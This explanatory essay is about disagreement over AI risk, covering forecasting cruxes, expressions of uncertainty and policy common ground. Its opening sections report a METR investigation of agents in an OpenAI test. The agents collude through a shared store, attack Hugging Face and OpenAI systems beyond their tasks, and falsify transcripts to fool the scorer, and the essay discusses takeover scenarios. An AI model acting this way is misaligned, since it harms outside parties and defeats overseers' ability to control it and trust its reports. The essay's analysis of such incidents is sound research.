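OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a known software weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from one another. Some agents were accidentally given impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

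The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But in their recorded reasoning, they assumed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags. Instead, they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR found falsified commands, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

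Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and they warn that the AI was often unreliable. Redwood Research (2026) adds that agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and that the break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigation covered neither, so it gives an incomplete picture of what the agents did.

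### What the 2023 questions had asked

The exact wording of the 2023 project's cruxes, which Rosenberg and colleagues give in an appendix, makes the attack less decisive, even though it sounds like the sort of event the participants were looking for when they chose the cruxes.

| Question, to resolve by 2030 | What would count as a "yes" | State after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | METR or a similar project concludes that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild" | Open |
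| Cyberattacks | At least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks rely on AI, and a security breach kills or injures at least 100 people | Open |
| Power-seeking and shutdown | Developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million, after it hacks, spreads itself or does something similar | Arguable |
| Deception | A leading model shows that it can deceive human experts for a sustained period | Arguable |
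| Warning shot | AI causes more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within three days | Open |

The dangerous-capabilities question was the best crux of 2023, but the attack meets few of its conditions. The agents gained access to systems they were not supposed to use, which might count as acquiring resources. But OpenAI had launched them, and METR's findings concern how they cooperated, not whether they could copy themselves or survive an attempt to switch them off. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, predicted in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. She evidently did not think they had shown this ability yet.

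The phrase "avoid deactivation" may cause trouble later because it covers very different achievements. An AI could avoid deactivation by renting computers from several companies and running a spare copy on each, or by breaking into secure computing centres and defending itself there. The first is much easier, and a sceptic could accept that it had happened and not be much alarmed.

If the answer is "yes", which the sceptics thought only 1% likely, they should learn more than they expected to. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeated the calculation with the concerned group's probabilities, the median amount the sceptics stood to learn was about 120 times as large.

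The cyberattacks question is a poor guide whatever the answer, because the median person in each group expected it to make practically no difference to their estimate of existential risk. The question could also cover criminals using AI as a tool, whereas the agents at Hugging Face attacked without anyone telling them to.

The question about power-seeking and shutdown comes closest to a "yes". Autonomous hacking is on its list of qualifying behaviour, so the agents have met the power-seeking half. The shutdown half is unresolved. METR did not examine OpenAI's response, and the wording leaves unclear whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling a system when the underlying model remains. By the 2023 estimates, even a clear "yes" would leave the two sides further apart than a "no". After a "yes", the median sceptic's estimate was 0.20% and the median concerned participant's was 30%,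 a gap of about 30 percentage points. After a "no", the estimates were 0.12% and 17.8%, a gap of less than 18 points.

The agents falsified records to fool an automatic scorer, but nobody has shown that they could keep deceiving human experts. Answers to the deception question suggest that if the agents had done so, the median sceptic would have become more worried. Surprisingly, the median concerned participant would have become slightly less worried, with an estimate of 18% instead of 21.3%. Perhaps some concerned participants thought an early, visible failure would make companies and governments more careful.

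### Two readings of the same attack

Cotra began the investigation expecting to find a few agents that had escaped separately and were looking for the answers to their tests. She was wrong about the number of agents, how much they communicated, what they were after, how willing they were to help each other and how hard they tried to falsify records. She now thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier to an AI takeover. She fears that future agents could hide inside an AI company, recruit newer models and gradually take control of its work.

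Several readers of her post were less alarmed. One suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do it. This is close to instrumental convergence, which the concerned group cites as a reason to worry. So two people can explain the attack in nearly the same way and disagree about whether that explanation is reassuring.

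Another reader asked why OpenAI had not used computers with no connection to the internet. If poor precautions were the cause, a sceptic can say that companies will learn to take better ones. A concerned person can answer that competition made them careless and will do so again. The concerned group had listed competitive pressure among its main arguments in 2023.

Cotra also reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A sceptic might cite this as evidence against the idea that AI will try to preserve itself above all else. Cotra finds this behaviour alarming because it helped the group achieve what no single agent could.

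In 2023, before any of this happened, one sceptic explained why even a "yes" on dangerous capabilities might not worry him. The AI might have the abilities only barely, it might never use them to harm anyone, and the discovery would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. One of the concerned participants said a "yes" would make her a bit less worried, because it would mean the tests worked.

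Even people who agree about the strength of the evidence can end up further apart, as the two engineers did after the first alarm. Suppose both sides think the attack is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% moves to 0.36%, and a concerned person who starts at 20% moves to 43%, so the gap grows from about 20 percentage points to more than 42. The engineers could scan the bridge again a minute later, but the two sides in the AI dispute have no such quick second test.

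It would help to ask people, before a result is known, how they would interpret it. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small trial of this that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran that year. They gave eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters several hypothetical findings about AI's ability to do AI research, and asked what would follow from each. If people had said in advance how they would interpret an event like the Hugging Face attack, we could compare their answers with how they interpreted the attack itself.

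### Numbers that conceal ignorance

Some of the disagreement may come from asking only for a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single figure mixes up what the evidence supports with what nobody knows. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the chance of a star at 1/3, based on the sides you have seen. Lohn instead gives two figures that count all six sides. The share known to have a star, 1/6, is the Belief in a star, and the share not known to be blank, 4/6, is its Plausibility.

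An expert can divide her view in the same way, into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn shows that two very different divisions can lie behind a probability of 25%:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 |

Each probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. The second expert has hardly any evidence either way and considers a catastrophe almost entirely plausible. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell the two experts apart. Lohn therefore recommends also asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

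These are good questions, and a sceptic who said "0.1%, but I am mostly guessing" would be easier to talk to than one who said only "0.1%". But misunderstandings probably don't explain most of the gap in the 2023 project, because the participants had weeks to explain what they meant. Answering the questions also doesn't settle how to act. The second expert will do almost nothing if she acts only on what her evidence supports, but a great deal if she guards against whatever she can't rule out. Her choice depends partly on which error she thinks would be worse.

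### What opponents agreed to do

The *AI 2027* writers have found much common ground with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The joint statement of November 2025 grew partly out of a workshop where people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

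Kapoor and colleagues agree on several practical points:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI systems should not have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test their systems, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection.
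- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Very rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

Eight months later, the Hugging Face attack gave people on all sides a reason to want most of these things. METR's investigation was the kind of independent check that the statement recommends, except that it happened after the damage and at OpenAI's invitation.

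They still disagree about why the measures are needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful, but expect other ways of controlling AI to help manage its effects. The *AI 2027* writers expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by AI Futures Project, rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough. Both sides can support research on alignment and control for now, but they would have to argue again if a government could fund only one.

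Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, and why someone committed to one has trouble understanding the other. But they accept that their own view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within the next decade.

The threshold rule from the dam example helps explain why people whose risk estimates are so far apart can support the same measures. At 20%, the median concerned participant should support any measure that would prevent a loss more than five times its cost. At 0.12%, the median sceptic needs the loss to be about 830 times the cost. They will disagree about measures that fall between these two ratios. Publishing a safety report costs little compared with losing most of humanity, so both could support it even if it reduced the risk only slightly.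 It may also be worth doing for other reasons, such as preventing ordinary accidents.

Some sceptics went further. One wrote in 2023 that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

### The harder case of slowing down

A slowdown is a much greater burden than a safety report. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a proposal for an international agreement to avoid a race to superintelligence, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Larsen told Axios that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one year. The reasons given for the proposal include loss of control over AI, but also mass unemployment, concentration of power, and governments' need for time to make policy. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could support the proposal for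 one of the other reasons.

People who expect AI to spread gradually can object that if the need for real-world testing already limits the pace of progress, a treaty adds costs and delays benefits without improving safety much. *AI 2027* rejects the premise that such limits are strict. It agrees with its opponents that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but a slowdown in building more powerful systems could leave people free to use the existing ones.

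The 2023 forecasts show how much this disagreement matters. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about an enforced international pause of at least six months. The median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 21.75% without the pause and 9% with it, while the median sceptic put it at 0.10% and 0.09%. The groups were closer on the proportional effect of regulation. If the United States adopted at least five of twelve proposed AI policies, the concerned median would fall from 27.8% to 18% and the sceptical median from 0.14% to 0.10%, each a reduction of roughly a third.

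There are two reasons to be cautious about those figures. In a quicker version of the regulation question, which required only four policies, the median sceptic expected no difference. A country that agrees to a pause may also differ in other ways from one that refuses, so the forecasts don't isolate the effect of the pause itself.

Another objection is that rivals might not slow down too. One of the concerned participants pointed out in 2023 that countries will find it harder to cooperate if they expect advanced AI to be a great strategic advantage. Governments may fear falling behind more as they take the technology more seriously. Predd, Baker and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) that securing AI's benefits requires international arrangements that keep competition between countries reasonably stable.

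Verification is meant to answer this objection, and experts can study it without agreeing on the probability of extinction. For example, they can study whether inspectors would detect a country's hidden large training run, and how soon. If inspectors could, someone who thinks the danger is serious but distrusts rival countries might come to support a slowdown, though someone who thinks the danger is tiny would need a different argument.
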